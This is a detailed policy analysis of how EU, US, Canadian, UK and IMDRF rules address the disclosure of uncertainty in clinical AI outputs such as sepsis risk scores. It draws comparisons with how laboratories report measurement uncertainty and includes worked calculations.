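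Predictive values come closer than sensitivity to what the doctor wants to know. The positive predictive value is the share of patients with a positive result who have the disease. It depends on both the software and how common the disease is. Suppose a sepsis alarm has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. If 22% of patients have sepsis, as in ImmunoScore's validation hospitals, about 72% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% have sepsis, about 32% are correct. A predictive value in the instructions could therefore mislead a hospital with different patients, unless the manufacturer also stated how common sepsis was in the study. Because it is an average across patients, it also doesn't measure output uncertainty.

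The analytical requirements are less useful for software that only combines test results. Precision here means how much repeated tests of the same sample differ, which is part of what laboratories call measurement uncertainty. The maker of a sepsis score does not control the hospital's analyser, and the listed performance measures do not explicitly include how much an error in one blood result would change the score.

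### Accuracy statements under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. According to MDCG (2025), joint guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, this includes AI devices in class IIa or above and in vitro diagnostics in class B or above, but not most class I devices or devices that a hospital makes for its own use. A sepsis model that a hospital built for its own emergency department would therefore not be high-risk on this basis, even if a commercial product that worked the same way would be.

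Three articles of the EU AI Act relate to uncertainty: Article 13 on transparency, Article 14 on human oversight, and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 15 requires the provider, who for a device is the manufacturer, to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the accuracy found in testing and that "can be expected", along with known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. For a sepsis score, these might include a new laboratory analyser or a hospital whose patients are much older than those in the study. The instructions must also describe performance in particular groups of people, where appropriate, and include information to help the reader interpret the output, where applicable.

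These articles leave manufacturers less discretion than Section 23 of the device rules and clearly require them to disclose a predictive tool's accuracy, but they do not require a confidence interval. A regulator could argue that the phrase "can be expected" implies one, because a sensitivity of 90% measured in a handful of patients and reported without an interval would mislead a hospital about what to expect. The argument is reasonable, but FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices explicitly recommends confidence intervals, and the European legislators could have done the same. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy, in cooperation with bodies that include metrology authorities. Stating the uncertainty of a result is routine in metrology, the science of measurement, so those methods might eventually include it.

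The Act addresses this information to "deployers". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. In hospital care, the deployer will usually be the hospital, not the doctor. MDCG warns that a deployer is not the same as a "user" in the device rules, which means any health professional or lay person who uses the device. A manufacturer could give the hospital excellent information under Article 13 without any of it reaching the emergency department.

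### Oversight by the people who use the software

Article 14 deals more with the clinician. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any particular situation to disregard that output. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the hospital to take.

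The article also names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for decisions, as clinical decision support software does. People can be aware of a bias and still not resist it, and a manufacturer might claim to satisfy this requirement with a paragraph in the training material. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should regulate the risk directly instead of only requiring awareness. A confidence score would be one way to go further, if it made clinicians' reliance on the software more appropriate.

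### Do the rules require a figure with each output?

The rules are more naturally read as not requiring software to report its confidence in each output. The AI Act refers to the accuracy of the system and puts that information in the instructions. *Recital 74*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, likewise places the expected performance metrics there. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that some systems will lack this ability. European legislators have also named specific features when they wanted them. The device rules require alarms on devices that monitor patients for life-threatening changes, and Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a "stop" button, but neither law mentions a confidence score.

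The best argument for a requirement starts from the design duties. Article 13 requires providers to design the system itself, not only write its instructions, so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation". If the software gives two patients the same result of 12%, a doctor cannot use the instructions to decide which result to distrust, because the instructions are the same for both. If the software has estimated that one result is much less certain but does not show this, it is hard to argue that the doctor can interpret both correctly.

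The device rules strengthen this case because Section 4 of Annex I requires manufacturers to control risks in a fixed order of priority. They must first reduce risk through safe design, then take protective measures such as alarms, and finally provide safety information such as warnings. If a sepsis score were unreliable for some patients, the manufacturer would first consider whether the software should withhold those results, then whether it should flag them on the screen, and only then rely on a warning in the instructions. MDCG applies the same order to human oversight and expects manufacturers to provide interpretation tools and "user interfaces that make AI outputs meaningful and trustworthy".

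However, these provisions require a result and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. A list of missing blood tests, a plain-language caution or better training might help a doctor interpret the output as well as a number would. The priority order also has a limit, because manufacturers need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefits and risks. Withholding every doubtful sepsis score could worsen that balance if doctors then missed treatable patients. Displaying the software's confidence scores would make correct interpretation less likely if the scores were badly calibrated or clinicians misread them.

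The case for a requirement is therefore strong when a product's errors vary greatly between patients, its uncertainty estimates are accurate, and its users demonstrably make better decisions when they see those estimates, but weak if any of these conditions is not met. A regulator could apply this reading to individual products, but could not use it to justify a general rule that every tool must show its uncertainty as a number. No court has yet had to choose between the readings, because Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices.

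### What applies in December 2026

The two device regulations apply now. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk devices were due to follow in August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Under a broader duty that already applies, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. For a hospital, this could include teaching doctors what a risk score means.

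A manufacturer that puts a high-risk system on the market before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter for public hospitals. A private clinic could therefore buy a sepsis score in 2031 whose manufacturer never had to follow Article 13, if the score was first sold before the 2028 deadline and its design had not significantly changed. The exception gives manufacturers a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterward, including any that would add an uncertainty display.

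The requirements may also be narrowed before they apply. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt measures identifying which AI Act requirements the device regulations already match or exceed in protecting people. Those requirements can then be limited for the devices concerned. The accuracy statement in Article 15 is an obvious candidate, because the device rules already require performance characteristics in the instructions. The provisions on automation bias would be harder to limit, since MDCG notes that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can comply with both sets of rules without duplicating work.

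In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, a revision of both device regulations that would, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, make them the primary framework for AI in medical devices. The proposal would move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Articles 13 to 15 do not apply directly to products under Section B, so any duty to help clinicians interpret an output would have to come from the device rules. The Omnibus made this move for machinery and required the Commission to write the corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules. It left medical devices in Section A, so Articles 13 to 15 are still scheduled to apply to them.

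Technical standards could settle much of the argument about wording. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard referenced in the Union's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard on human oversight could, for instance, specify when software should display its confidence and how the manufacturer should test the display. But in July 2026 the legislators still described the AI Act's standards as delayed, and they told the Commission to request further ones to help manufacturers comply with the Act and the product rules together. Manufacturers therefore had no harmonised standard under the Act that specified whether correct interpretation of an output requires a statement of its uncertainty.

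### A sepsis score under both laws

Suppose a company sells a sepsis score in the European Union that works like ImmunoScore and is covered by the Medical Device Regulation. The table lists what the company must provide that relates to uncertainty. The duties dated 2028 would apply if the company launches the product after the AI Act's requirements take effect and nobody has limited those requirements by then.

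| What the company must provide | Rule | Where | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of accuracy | Device rules, Section 15 | Not specified | Now |
| Intended patients and users, and performance characteristics | Device rules, Section 23 | Instructions | Now |
| Residual risks | Device rules, Sections 4 and 23 | Information supplied with the device, including the instructions | Now |
| Accuracy metrics, and circumstances that may affect accuracy | AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Instructions | August 2028 |
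| Performance in particular groups, when appropriate | AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions | August 2028 |
| Help with interpreting the output, where applicable | AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions | August 2028 |
| Means for clinicians to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias | AI Act, Article 14 | Software design, or measures for the hospital | August 2028 |

Today the company would have to describe the adults the score is intended for and report how well the score performed. One residual risk is that a low score may be falsely reassuring. About 3% of the patients in ImmunoScore's lowest band had sepsis, and a company with similar results could hardly leave this risk out. It could state the limits of accuracy by giving the interval around that percentage, but it could also argue that describing the tested patients was enough.

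From August 2028 the instructions would also have to explain how to read the score, including that it is not a probability. If the company's own tests showed that doctors still read it as a percentage, explaining it in the instructions would no longer convincingly satisfy Article 14 or the device rules' preference for safe design. The company would probably have to change the screen. It could add the words "not a percentage" or show the observed frequency for each band, but neither would tell the doctor how uncertain the score was for an individual patient.

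## What other regulators ask for, and how the regimes compare

If the company also sold its sepsis score in Canada or the United Kingdom, it would find official advice that deals with uncertainty more directly than the European laws do. In 2024 the American, Canadian and British regulators jointly recommended that manufacturers communicate confidence intervals for a device's outputs. Health Canada, the federal health department, has proposed that manufacturers estimate the uncertainty of those outputs when they apply for a licence. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators develop common approaches, now lists failure to explain the probability of error as a risk. This advice is not binding, and it does not clearly recommend putting an uncertainty figure beside every result.

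### The joint transparency principles

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), FDA and Health Canada wrote a shared set of principles, which MHRA published as *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) and FDA published as *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The three regulators list "confidence intervals associated with the provided outputs" among the limitations that it is good practice to communicate.

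Taken literally, these words describe output uncertainty, so a sepsis risk of 12% would come with an interval for that patient, as the 59% in the CRASH calculator does. But the other items in the list, such as known biases, concern the device as a whole, and the regulators' summary table shortens the phrase to "confidence intervals". A manufacturer might take that to mean the interval around the software's sensitivity, and a company that printed only that interval could still say it had followed the advice. The literal reading is probably better, because sensitivity is not an output.

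Intervals also do not suit every product. Software that labels a scan "tumour" or "no tumour" gives no number to put an interval around, unless it also shows the probability behind the label. A confidence score would suit it better, but the principles do not mention confidence scores.

The regulators' advice on timing may be more useful. They suggest that manufacturers could give targeted information, such as an on-screen warning, at a high-risk step or when the input or output has certain features. A sepsis score, for example, could show a warning only when an important blood result is missing or the interval is very wide. Doctors would see fewer warnings and might take each one more seriously. However, the manufacturer would have to decide how wide an interval should trigger the warning, and doctors might assume that a score without a warning was right.

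The regulators also expect that sharing information openly, including known gaps, can foster trust and encourage adoption. This aim differs from appropriate reliance, because a confidence figure that works properly should lower a doctor's trust in some outputs. A manufacturer therefore could not judge the figure by whether doctors trusted the software more.

### The International Medical Device Regulators Forum

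IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles. According to *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025), they are practically identical to principles the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada presented in 2021.

Under the sixth principle, developers should consider uncertainty and variability in the device's inputs, outputs and conditions of use when designing the model. The ninth principle covers what users should receive, including performance in appropriate subgroups, known limitations and, as far as possible, the basis for the output. It does not mention uncertainty. Suppose a developer found that its sepsis score was erratic in patients without a lactate result. It could follow both principles by improving the model and mentioning the problem as a known limitation,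 without giving doctors any estimate of the remaining error.

Under the seventh principle, developers assess how well the device and its users perform together, including whether users understand the outputs and whether they might rely on them too much. A developer who adds a confidence score therefore has reason to check how doctors interpret it.

IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, April 2026) goes further. Among the risks related to information, it lists incomplete presentation, including "lack of explanation on probability of error". Manufacturers have to evaluate any such risk, reduce it to an acceptable level and show that the device's benefits outweigh whatever risk remains. IMDRF also wants them to test with users whether their controls for information-related risks work. A company that followed the draft would have to consider how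 doctors learn that a sepsis score may be wrong, choose a way to tell them, and check that they understood.

The company would not have to state the uncertainty as a number. The forum's list of labelling contents includes measured performance and help with interpreting the output, but not an interval or an error probability. It is also unclear whether the forum means the software's overall error rate or the chance that a particular result is wrong.

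The draft also lists risks that an uncertainty display could increase, such as information overload and the dismissal of outputs. IMDRF warns that complex outputs without clarifying information may impede decisions and overburden users in emergencies. An interval beside a sepsis score could clarify the score or add complexity. The company would have to test the display on doctors under time pressure to find out which.

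IMDRF uses a thermometer to show that one model can produce several kinds of output. The thermometer could display a temperature in degrees, one of the words "subnormal", "normal" and "fever", or a positive or negative result for fever. IMDRF argues that each kind needs a different evaluation, but the example also bears on disclosure. Suppose fever starts at 38.0°C and the estimate may be wrong by 0.2°C. The thermometer would display "normal" for both 36.8°C and 37.9°C, although only the second patient might really have a fever. Unless the thermometer also displayed the temperature, a nurse would need a warning to notice the borderline case.

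The draft also uses "uncertainty" to define perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word in a text. IMDRF mentions perplexity as a possible metric for evaluating such models. But low perplexity doesn't mean a statement is true. A model that summarises medical records might give "no known drug allergies" a high probability and write it about a patient who is allergic to penicillin. A manufacturer who turned perplexity into a confidence score would need separate evidence that the score was lower when the summary was wrong.

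The forum gives manufacturers factors to consider when deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable, but no figures. The factors include how serious the condition is, whether a later check could catch an error, and whether treatment starts automatically. By these criteria, more uncertainty could be acceptable in software that prompts a radiologist to look again at a scan than in software that controls an insulin pump.

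The forum says its draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and it leaves individual jurisdictions to apply some or all of it.

### Canada

Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023), published as a draft that September, dealt with both performance uncertainty and output uncertainty. Later versions may word these points differently. A bulletin from the law firm Fasken, *Pre-Market Considerations for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), reports that Health Canada released its guidance on 5 February 2025, and Health Canada's *Guidance documents on medical devices* now lists a version dated 1 April 2026.

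In the draft, Health Canada suggested that a manufacturer applying for a licence include an estimate of the uncertainty of the software's outputs, supporting evidence, and a justification of the method. The justification matters because a program's "uncertainty" may not be its chance of being wrong. The manufacturer of a program like the lung cancer model that Wang and colleagues described would have been asked to explain why its figure was a reasonable guide to error.

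This estimate would go to the regulator. For users, Health Canada suggested that the labelling give detailed test results, including results for appropriate subgroups and the uncertainty in performance, for example as confidence intervals. It also suggested that the labelling explain how to interpret any information the software provides with each output, such as confidence scores. A company would therefore explain a confidence score only if its software displayed one.

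In the draft, Health Canada also wanted manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in their reference standard, the set of answers developers treat as correct when they measure accuracy. If three other physicians had judged the cases in ImmunoScore's validation study, they might have decided some differently, which would have changed the tool's measured accuracy even though its scores stayed the same. Confidence intervals usually account for the limited number of patients but not for doubtful diagnoses.

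Health Canada (2025) describes its guidance documents as "administrative, not legal, instruments". The 2023 draft listed information for manufacturers to consider, and those who lacked some of it could justify the omission or offer an alternative. But a manufacturer needs a licence for a device in Class II, III or IV (Class I carries the lowest risk), and Health Canada may request more information before or after granting one.

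The Minister of Health can also attach binding conditions to some licences. According to the draft, these can require the manufacturer to test the device further and submit the results. Health Canada could use such a condition if a small study had left a sepsis tool's sensitivity uncertain. It is less clear whether the Minister could also use one to require the manufacturer to show doctors an uncertainty interval.

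### The United Kingdom

MHRA explores regulatory problems with real products through a programme called the AI Airlock. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records a February 2026 discussion among people from industry, the health service, universities and regulators about when a product built on a large language model becomes a medical device. The agency states that the report is not its policy, so the report shows how some informed people think about uncertain wording, not what the law requires.

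The delegates regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice and thought that software that displayed it would probably qualify as a device. They did not regard "You may have this disease" as medical advice, because it leaves the decision to the user. FDA was stricter about wording in 2022.

If MHRA adopted the delegates' view, a developer might avoid regulation by adding the word "may" to every answer. This would look like disclosure of uncertainty, but users could not tell a likely diagnosis from an unlikely one, because both would carry the same word. The delegates also saw risk predictions linked to a condition as a sign of a medical purpose. A developer who replaced "may" with "60% probability" could therefore make the product more likely to count as a device, much as under FDA's 2022 guidance. The delegates partly guarded against this by arguing that what a product does, and the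 risks it poses, should count for more than its stated purpose or a disclaimer.

They also pointed out that a low error rate can still affect many patients when a product is widely used, and that some errors matter more than others. One product they discussed, TORTUS, turns consultations into clinical notes. If such a product made a serious mistake in 0.5% of notes, a million consultations would produce 5,000 notes with serious mistakes. A wrong allergy would usually be more dangerous than a wrong date for a past appointment. A single confidence score for the whole note would not tell the doctor which sentence to check.

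### The regimes side by side

The table compares the main texts. It covers the United Kingdom through the joint principles, because the Airlock report does not set policy.

| Text | Performance figures in labelling | Intervals around those figures | Figure with each output | Withholding outputs | Proof that users understand | Binding or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on exempt software (2026) | Recommended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; missing data should be shown | No rule | Plain language recommended | Advisory |
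| US draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | Recommended | Recommended | Allowed, but no general recommendation | No rule; warns that filters may discard hard cases | Information should be comprehensible | Advisory draft |
| US special controls for three device types | Required | Required for radiological triage | Not required | No rule | Cardiovascular tools: maker must assess risk of misinterpretation | Binding |
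| US rules for certified health records | Required, with some exceptions | Not specified | Not required | No rule | Plain language required | Binding for certification; repeal proposed |
| EU device regulations | Required | Not explicit; "limits of accuracy" may imply them | Not explicit | No specific rule; safe design comes first | Readily understood terms required | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Required | Not explicit | Not explicit; users must be able to interpret outputs | No specific rule | Design must allow correct interpretation | Binding for devices from August 2028 |
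| Joint US, Canadian and UK principles (2024) | Encouraged | Encouraged, on one reading | Interval encouraged, on the literal reading | No rule | Design methods that help validate transparency | Advisory |
| IMDRF principles (2025) | Recommended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No rule | Assessment of user understanding recommended | Advisory |
| IMDRF draft framework (2026) | Recommended | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; unexplained probability of error is a risk | No rule | Tests with users recommended | Advisory draft |
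| Health Canada draft (2023) | Recommended | Recommended | Explanation recommended if a score appears | No rule | Usability tests are one possible form of evidence | Advisory draft; later versions exist |

All these regulators want users to know something about how well the software performs, and most let the manufacturer decide how to present it. None of the texts clearly requires a confidence figure with each output, and none sets a level of uncertainty at which software must withhold its result. FDA's discussion paper on generative AI comes closest to a rule on withholding, because it would test whether a device hands questions over to a clinician when appropriate. FDA, the European legislators, IMDRF and Health Canada are all concerned about over-reliance, but none prescribes a confidence figure as the remedy.

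The regimes differ most clearly on intervals around performance figures. The United States requires them for radiological triage software, and the FDA and Health Canada drafts recommend them, while the European laws and the IMDRF texts do not mention them. Technical difficulty cannot explain this difference, since a manufacturer that has tested its software can usually calculate the intervals from its existing results. The regulators also differ on who should learn about output uncertainty. FDA and Health Canada mainly sought that information for their own reviewers, whereas the joint principles, read literally, would give it to users. A company could therefore estimate the uncertainty of its sepsis score for a Canadian licence application, then sell the product in Canada and probably in Europe without showing the estimate to any doctor.

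## What laboratory reports and other mandated disclosures show

Medical laboratories have long had to know how uncertain their measurements are, but they seldom have to tell the doctor who ordered the test. The range that doctors usually see beside a blood result is the reference interval, which contains the central 95% of results in a healthy reference population. It is not a margin of error. The measurement uncertainty, the range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity measured, usually stays in the laboratory's files.

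Since September 2024, mammography clinics across the United States have had to tell women when dense breast tissue makes their result less reliable. The US labelling for pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, gives their accuracy, but the screen shows a single number.

### What a laboratory must know and what it must report

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) govern American laboratories that test patients' samples. The government's online copy of the rules, eCFR's *Analytic Systems* (2026), sets out what a laboratory must do before it reports results from a new test, unless the test is simple enough to be exempt. If FDA has cleared the test, section 493.1253 requires the laboratory to show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and precision, and to check that the manufacturer's reference intervals suit its own patients. A laboratory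 that modifies a test or develops its own must establish these figures itself.

A laboratory normally has to measure at least two control samples with different concentrations each day it runs a quantitative test. It may not report patients' results unless the controls meet its criteria.

Laboratories have to give the doctor much less of this information. Section 493.1291 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the laboratory to make reference intervals available to the person who ordered the test. The laboratory has to supply performance specifications, such as accuracy and precision, only on request.

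ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, makes a similar division. *Measurement Uncertainty Guide* (Gulati and Becker, 2026), written for the College of American Pathologists' accreditation programme, quotes the 2022 edition's clause on uncertainty. A laboratory must evaluate the measurement uncertainty of its quantitative results where relevant, compare it with a performance target, review it regularly and give it to users who ask. If an estimate is impossible or irrelevant for a test, the laboratory must document why.

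The standard's list of what a report should contain (ISO, 2022) includes reference intervals and clinical decision limits (cut-offs for diagnosis or treatment) "as necessary", but not measurement uncertainty. Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, contrasts this with ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, which requires uncertainty in reports. A laboratory that tests drinking water may therefore have to disclose more about its error than one that tests blood.

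National accreditation standards can require less than the international standard. In *Are accreditation standards fit for measurement uncertainty in clinical laboratories?*, Aljohani (2026) compared seven Saudi accreditation standards with ISO 15189. Most of them fully matched its requirements for quality control and calibration, but none explicitly mentioned measurement uncertainty.

For an ordinary blood test, the calculation is not difficult. A 2019 technical specification, ISO/TS 20914, explains it with worked examples, according to *A New International Standard*, a commentary from three British professional bodies (IBMS, RCPath and ACB). In Gulati and Becker's example for potassium, a laboratory measures control material 107 times over six months and gets an average of 4.19 mmol/L, with a standard deviation of 0.262. The laboratory would normally combine this standard deviation with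 the uncertainty of the calibrator, the material of known concentration that sets the analyser's scale, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, but the example treats the calibrator's uncertainty as zero. Multiplying 0.262 by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.51, so the 95% range is about 3.7 to 4.7 mmol/L.

Other laboratories can do much better. *Measurement uncertainty in laboratory reports*, by Padoan, Sciacovelli and colleagues, gives an uncertainty for potassium of only 0.06 mmol/L either way at their hospital in Padua. A doctor could see the same result of 4.2 from each laboratory, although one measurement would be more than eight times as uncertain as the other.

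Few laboratories volunteer their measurement uncertainty. In Westgard QC's *MU Survey 2024*, fewer than 7% of medium-sized laboratories that calculated it routinely reported it. In Westgard's breakdown by size, the largest laboratories were the most likely to calculate it and the least likely to report it. Some laboratories explain uncertainty outside their test reports. *Measurement Uncertainty (MU) in Chemical Pathology*, a web page from Gloucestershire Hospitals, an English hospital trust, uses a made-up test to tell clinicians that a "serum rhubarb" result of 64 could really lie between 61 and 67. Such a page resembles disclosing a software product's uncertainty in its labelling.

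Clinicians rarely use their right to ask for the figure. Westgard (2024) reports that 41.5% of laboratories had never had a request from a clinician, down from over half in 2015, and that the share receiving regular requests remained below 5%. The survey covered more than 1,300 laboratories in over 110 countries, but they volunteered for it, and the company that ran it sells quality-control products and openly criticizes measurement uncertainty. Even so, a rule requiring software manufacturers to supply uncertainty figures on request would probably get them to few clinicians.

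### Three calculations

A healthy person's test result can be flagged as abnormal even if the laboratory makes no errors, because a reference interval by definition excludes 5% of healthy people. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one result falls outside its interval is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Many tests in a real panel are related, so the actual chance is usually lower, but a doctor who treated every flagged result as a sign of disease would still investigate many healthy people.

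Measurement error widens the reference interval, but a doctor cannot tell by how much. Padoan and colleagues divide the variance in healthy people's results into test error, natural variation within each person, and differences between people. In Padua, the standard deviation of the sodium test was about half that of the healthy population. For haemoglobin, the proportion was about 2%. The two reference intervals would look equally informative on a report, but a sodium result near the limit is much less certain to be on the right side of it than a haemoglobin result.

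A sodium result of 143.9 mmol/L is inside the Padua reference interval of 136 to 145, but its 95% uncertainty range runs from 141.7 to 146.2. In a simulation, Padoan and colleagues found that, among results inside the reference interval, the uncertainty range crossed a limit for 8.6% of sodium results but only 0.2% of haemoglobin results. The sodium figure is probably too low, because the standard deviations they give imply that a range that wide would cross a limit for more than a quarter of those results.

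The second calculation concerns the diabetes cut-off for HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, and a result of 6.5% or above indicates diabetes. Suppose the test has a coefficient of variation of 2%, meaning that its standard deviation is 2% of the result. At 6.5% the standard deviation is 0.13 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 6.2% to 6.8%. For any result from 6.3% to 6.7%, the 95% range includes values on both sides of the cut-off.

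A doctor may not need to see this range. Under diabetes guidelines, doctors generally need a second abnormal result before diagnosing a patient who has no clear symptoms, which deals with much of the uncertainty without reporting it to them. A regulator could similarly require a confirmatory test when software gives a result near a cut-off, but only if a suitable test exists and there is time to do it.

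The third calculation tells a doctor whether a patient's result has really changed. Suppose the test varies by 3% and a healthy person's level naturally varies by 5%. The combined variation of one result is the square root of 3² + 5², or about 5.8%. The difference between two results varies more than either result does, by a factor of √2, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the limit that 95% of chance differences stay within:

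1.96 × √2 × √(3² + 5²) = 2.77 × 5.83 ≈ 16%

If the first result is 100 and the second is 112, chance could easily explain the rise, but a real change is more likely if the second is 120. Laboratory specialists use the term "reference change value" for the smallest difference that suggests a real change.

In *Utilization of biological variation data in the interpretation of laboratory test results*, Ozturk Emre, Karpuzoglu and colleagues (2020) asked 399 Turkish clinicians about two patients whose results had changed. One was taking a drug that might harm the liver, and her level of ALT, a liver enzyme, had risen. The other had higher cholesterol than three months earlier. The last column of the table gives the reference change value, calculated from the variation figures that Padoan and colleagues used.

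| Test | First result | Second result | Reference interval | Change | Change needed to exceed chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT (IU/L) | 40 | 60 | 7 to 45 | 50% | About 55% |
| Cholesterol (mg/dL) | 140 | 190 | Below 200 | 36% | About 17% |

A laboratory report would flag the second ALT result because it is above the reference interval, although the rise is within the range of chance. It would not flag the cholesterol result, although that rise is probably real. A doctor who relied on the reference intervals would worry about the less convincing change. The ALT result is still not safe to ignore, because a drug reaction could have caused it.

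None of the clinicians used a reference change value for either patient. Only 3.5% knew that test results vary naturally within a person, while 60.4% knew about variation from the laboratory or sample handling. About a fifth did not think the cholesterol change was significant. Most worked in university or teaching hospitals, yet 82% recalled nothing on the subject from their medical training. The interviewers tested only what clinicians knew without help, and a printed figure might have spared them the calculation.

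### Whether to print the uncertainty

In *What information on measurement uncertainty should be communicated to clinicians, and how?*, Plebani, Sciacovelli and colleagues argue for printing measurement uncertainty on laboratory reports. Doctors interpret a result by comparing it with something such as a reference interval, a cut-off or an earlier result, and near a limit they may misclassify a patient if they do not know how precise the measurement is. In 2004, however, Plebani thought that, at least for some tests that doctors compare with a cut-off, the laboratory should reduce its error as far as possible and leave the uncertainty off the report.

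In the newer proposal, what the report prints depends on how the test is used. For results compared with a reference interval, Plebani and colleagues considered printing the uncertainty as a number, a percentage or a 95% range around the result. They prefer the range because the doctor then has nothing to calculate. For tests that track a disease over time, they think measurement uncertainty has little clinical value and would print the reference change value instead. Software could make the same distinction. A doctor following a patient's sepsis score from hour to hour may care more about whether a ten-point rise is meaningful than about the interval around the latest score.

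Laboratory staff have raised several objections. One respondent quoted anonymously by Westgard (2015), in *MU Survey 2015*, argued that clinical cut-offs already allow for measurement error, because the error affects how well a cut-off separates sick people from healthy ones. On this view, a printed range makes the doctor count the same error twice. A patient whose result is above the cut-off may then miss treatment that the guidelines recommend, because the lower end of the range is below the cut-off. The argument is persuasive if the laboratory's test is about as precise as the tests in the studies behind the cut-off. If it is much less precise, the cut-off does not allow for the extra error, and the doctor has reason to be cautious.

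Another objection is that the printed range would be too narrow. Laboratories usually estimate it from control samples, which do not reflect how the blood was drawn or how the patient's level varies from day to day. Specialists in blood clotting made this point in a 2025 discussion on the website Fritsma Factor. Oosterhuis, Bayat and Armbruster, in *The use of error and uncertainty methods in the medical laboratory*, likewise note that measurement error is only part of the uncertainty in a diagnosis.

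With Padua's figures, the measurement uncertainty around an ALT result of 40 gives a range of about 37 to 43. Including natural variation within the person widens the range to about 24 to 56. A doctor who saw only the first range could easily conclude that the patient's usual level was close to 40. ISO 15189 partly addresses this problem by requiring laboratories to consider other sources of uncertainty, such as biological variation, when answering questions about measurement uncertainty. Intervals from predictive models are also too narrow when they account for the size of the development sample but not for differences between hospitals.

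Some laboratories also worry about their reputation. A respondent in the 2015 survey described a regional meeting of about 50 people, none of whom planned to calculate measurement uncertainty soon, because they feared that doctors and patients would accuse them of inaccurate testing. The first software company to show wide intervals might have the same fear, especially if a competitor with equally uncertain predictions showed none. A rule that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of going first, which is a reason to make disclosure mandatory.

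Another respondent's laboratory spent nearly 200 hours calculating uncertainty for accreditation, and nobody looked at the calculations again. A different laboratory left the uncertainty off its reports but used it to decide how many digits to print, so that doctors would not read meaning into trivial changes. The makers of a sepsis score could do this too, for instance by showing 12% instead of 12.4%, but rounding every patient's score the same way would not show which predictions were least certain.

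There is little evidence about how doctors react to a printed uncertainty figure. The Padua laboratory added "total error" to its reports for some tests and the reference change value for others. According to Plebani and colleagues, some physicians were concerned at first, particularly about the word "error", but most users were satisfied, especially with the reference change value. This is the laboratory's own account and includes no comparison group, so it cannot show whether doctors made better decisions or simply liked having more information. It does suggest that wording matters, since "total error" sounded to some doctors like an admission of a mistake. "Low confidence" beside a risk score might sound like one too.

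*Primary care physicians' challenges in ordering clinical laboratory tests and interpreting results* describes a 2011 survey in which American physicians reported being unsure how to interpret results in 8.3% of the visits for which they ordered diagnostic tests. But only 5.6% of those invited responded, and a doctor may be unsure what a result means without doubting the measurement.

### Why a prediction is harder to check than a blood test

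Laboratories can estimate their error by testing the same thing repeatedly and comparing the results with a known value. CLIA requires laboratories that set their own calibration procedures to use, if possible, materials traceable to a reference method or to a material of known value. A predicted sepsis risk can't be checked this way, because nobody can prepare a control patient whose true risk is exactly 12%. Entering the same record repeatedly would show only whether the program gives consistent results.

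Developers can instead compare predictions with what happened to groups of patients, but this takes longer. A hospital might need months of outcomes to discover that a risk model has gone wrong, whereas a laboratory can usually detect a faulty analyser from that morning's controls. The comparison may also be unreliable. Physicians can disagree about who had sepsis, and treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. If a high risk score leads doctors to prevent a patient's cardiac arrest, the record will show a high score and no arrest.

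The uncertainty of a potassium test depends mainly on the concentration and the method, so one short table can cover nearly every patient. The uncertainty of a software prediction varies more between patients, and the software may lose its calibration when another hospital adopts it.

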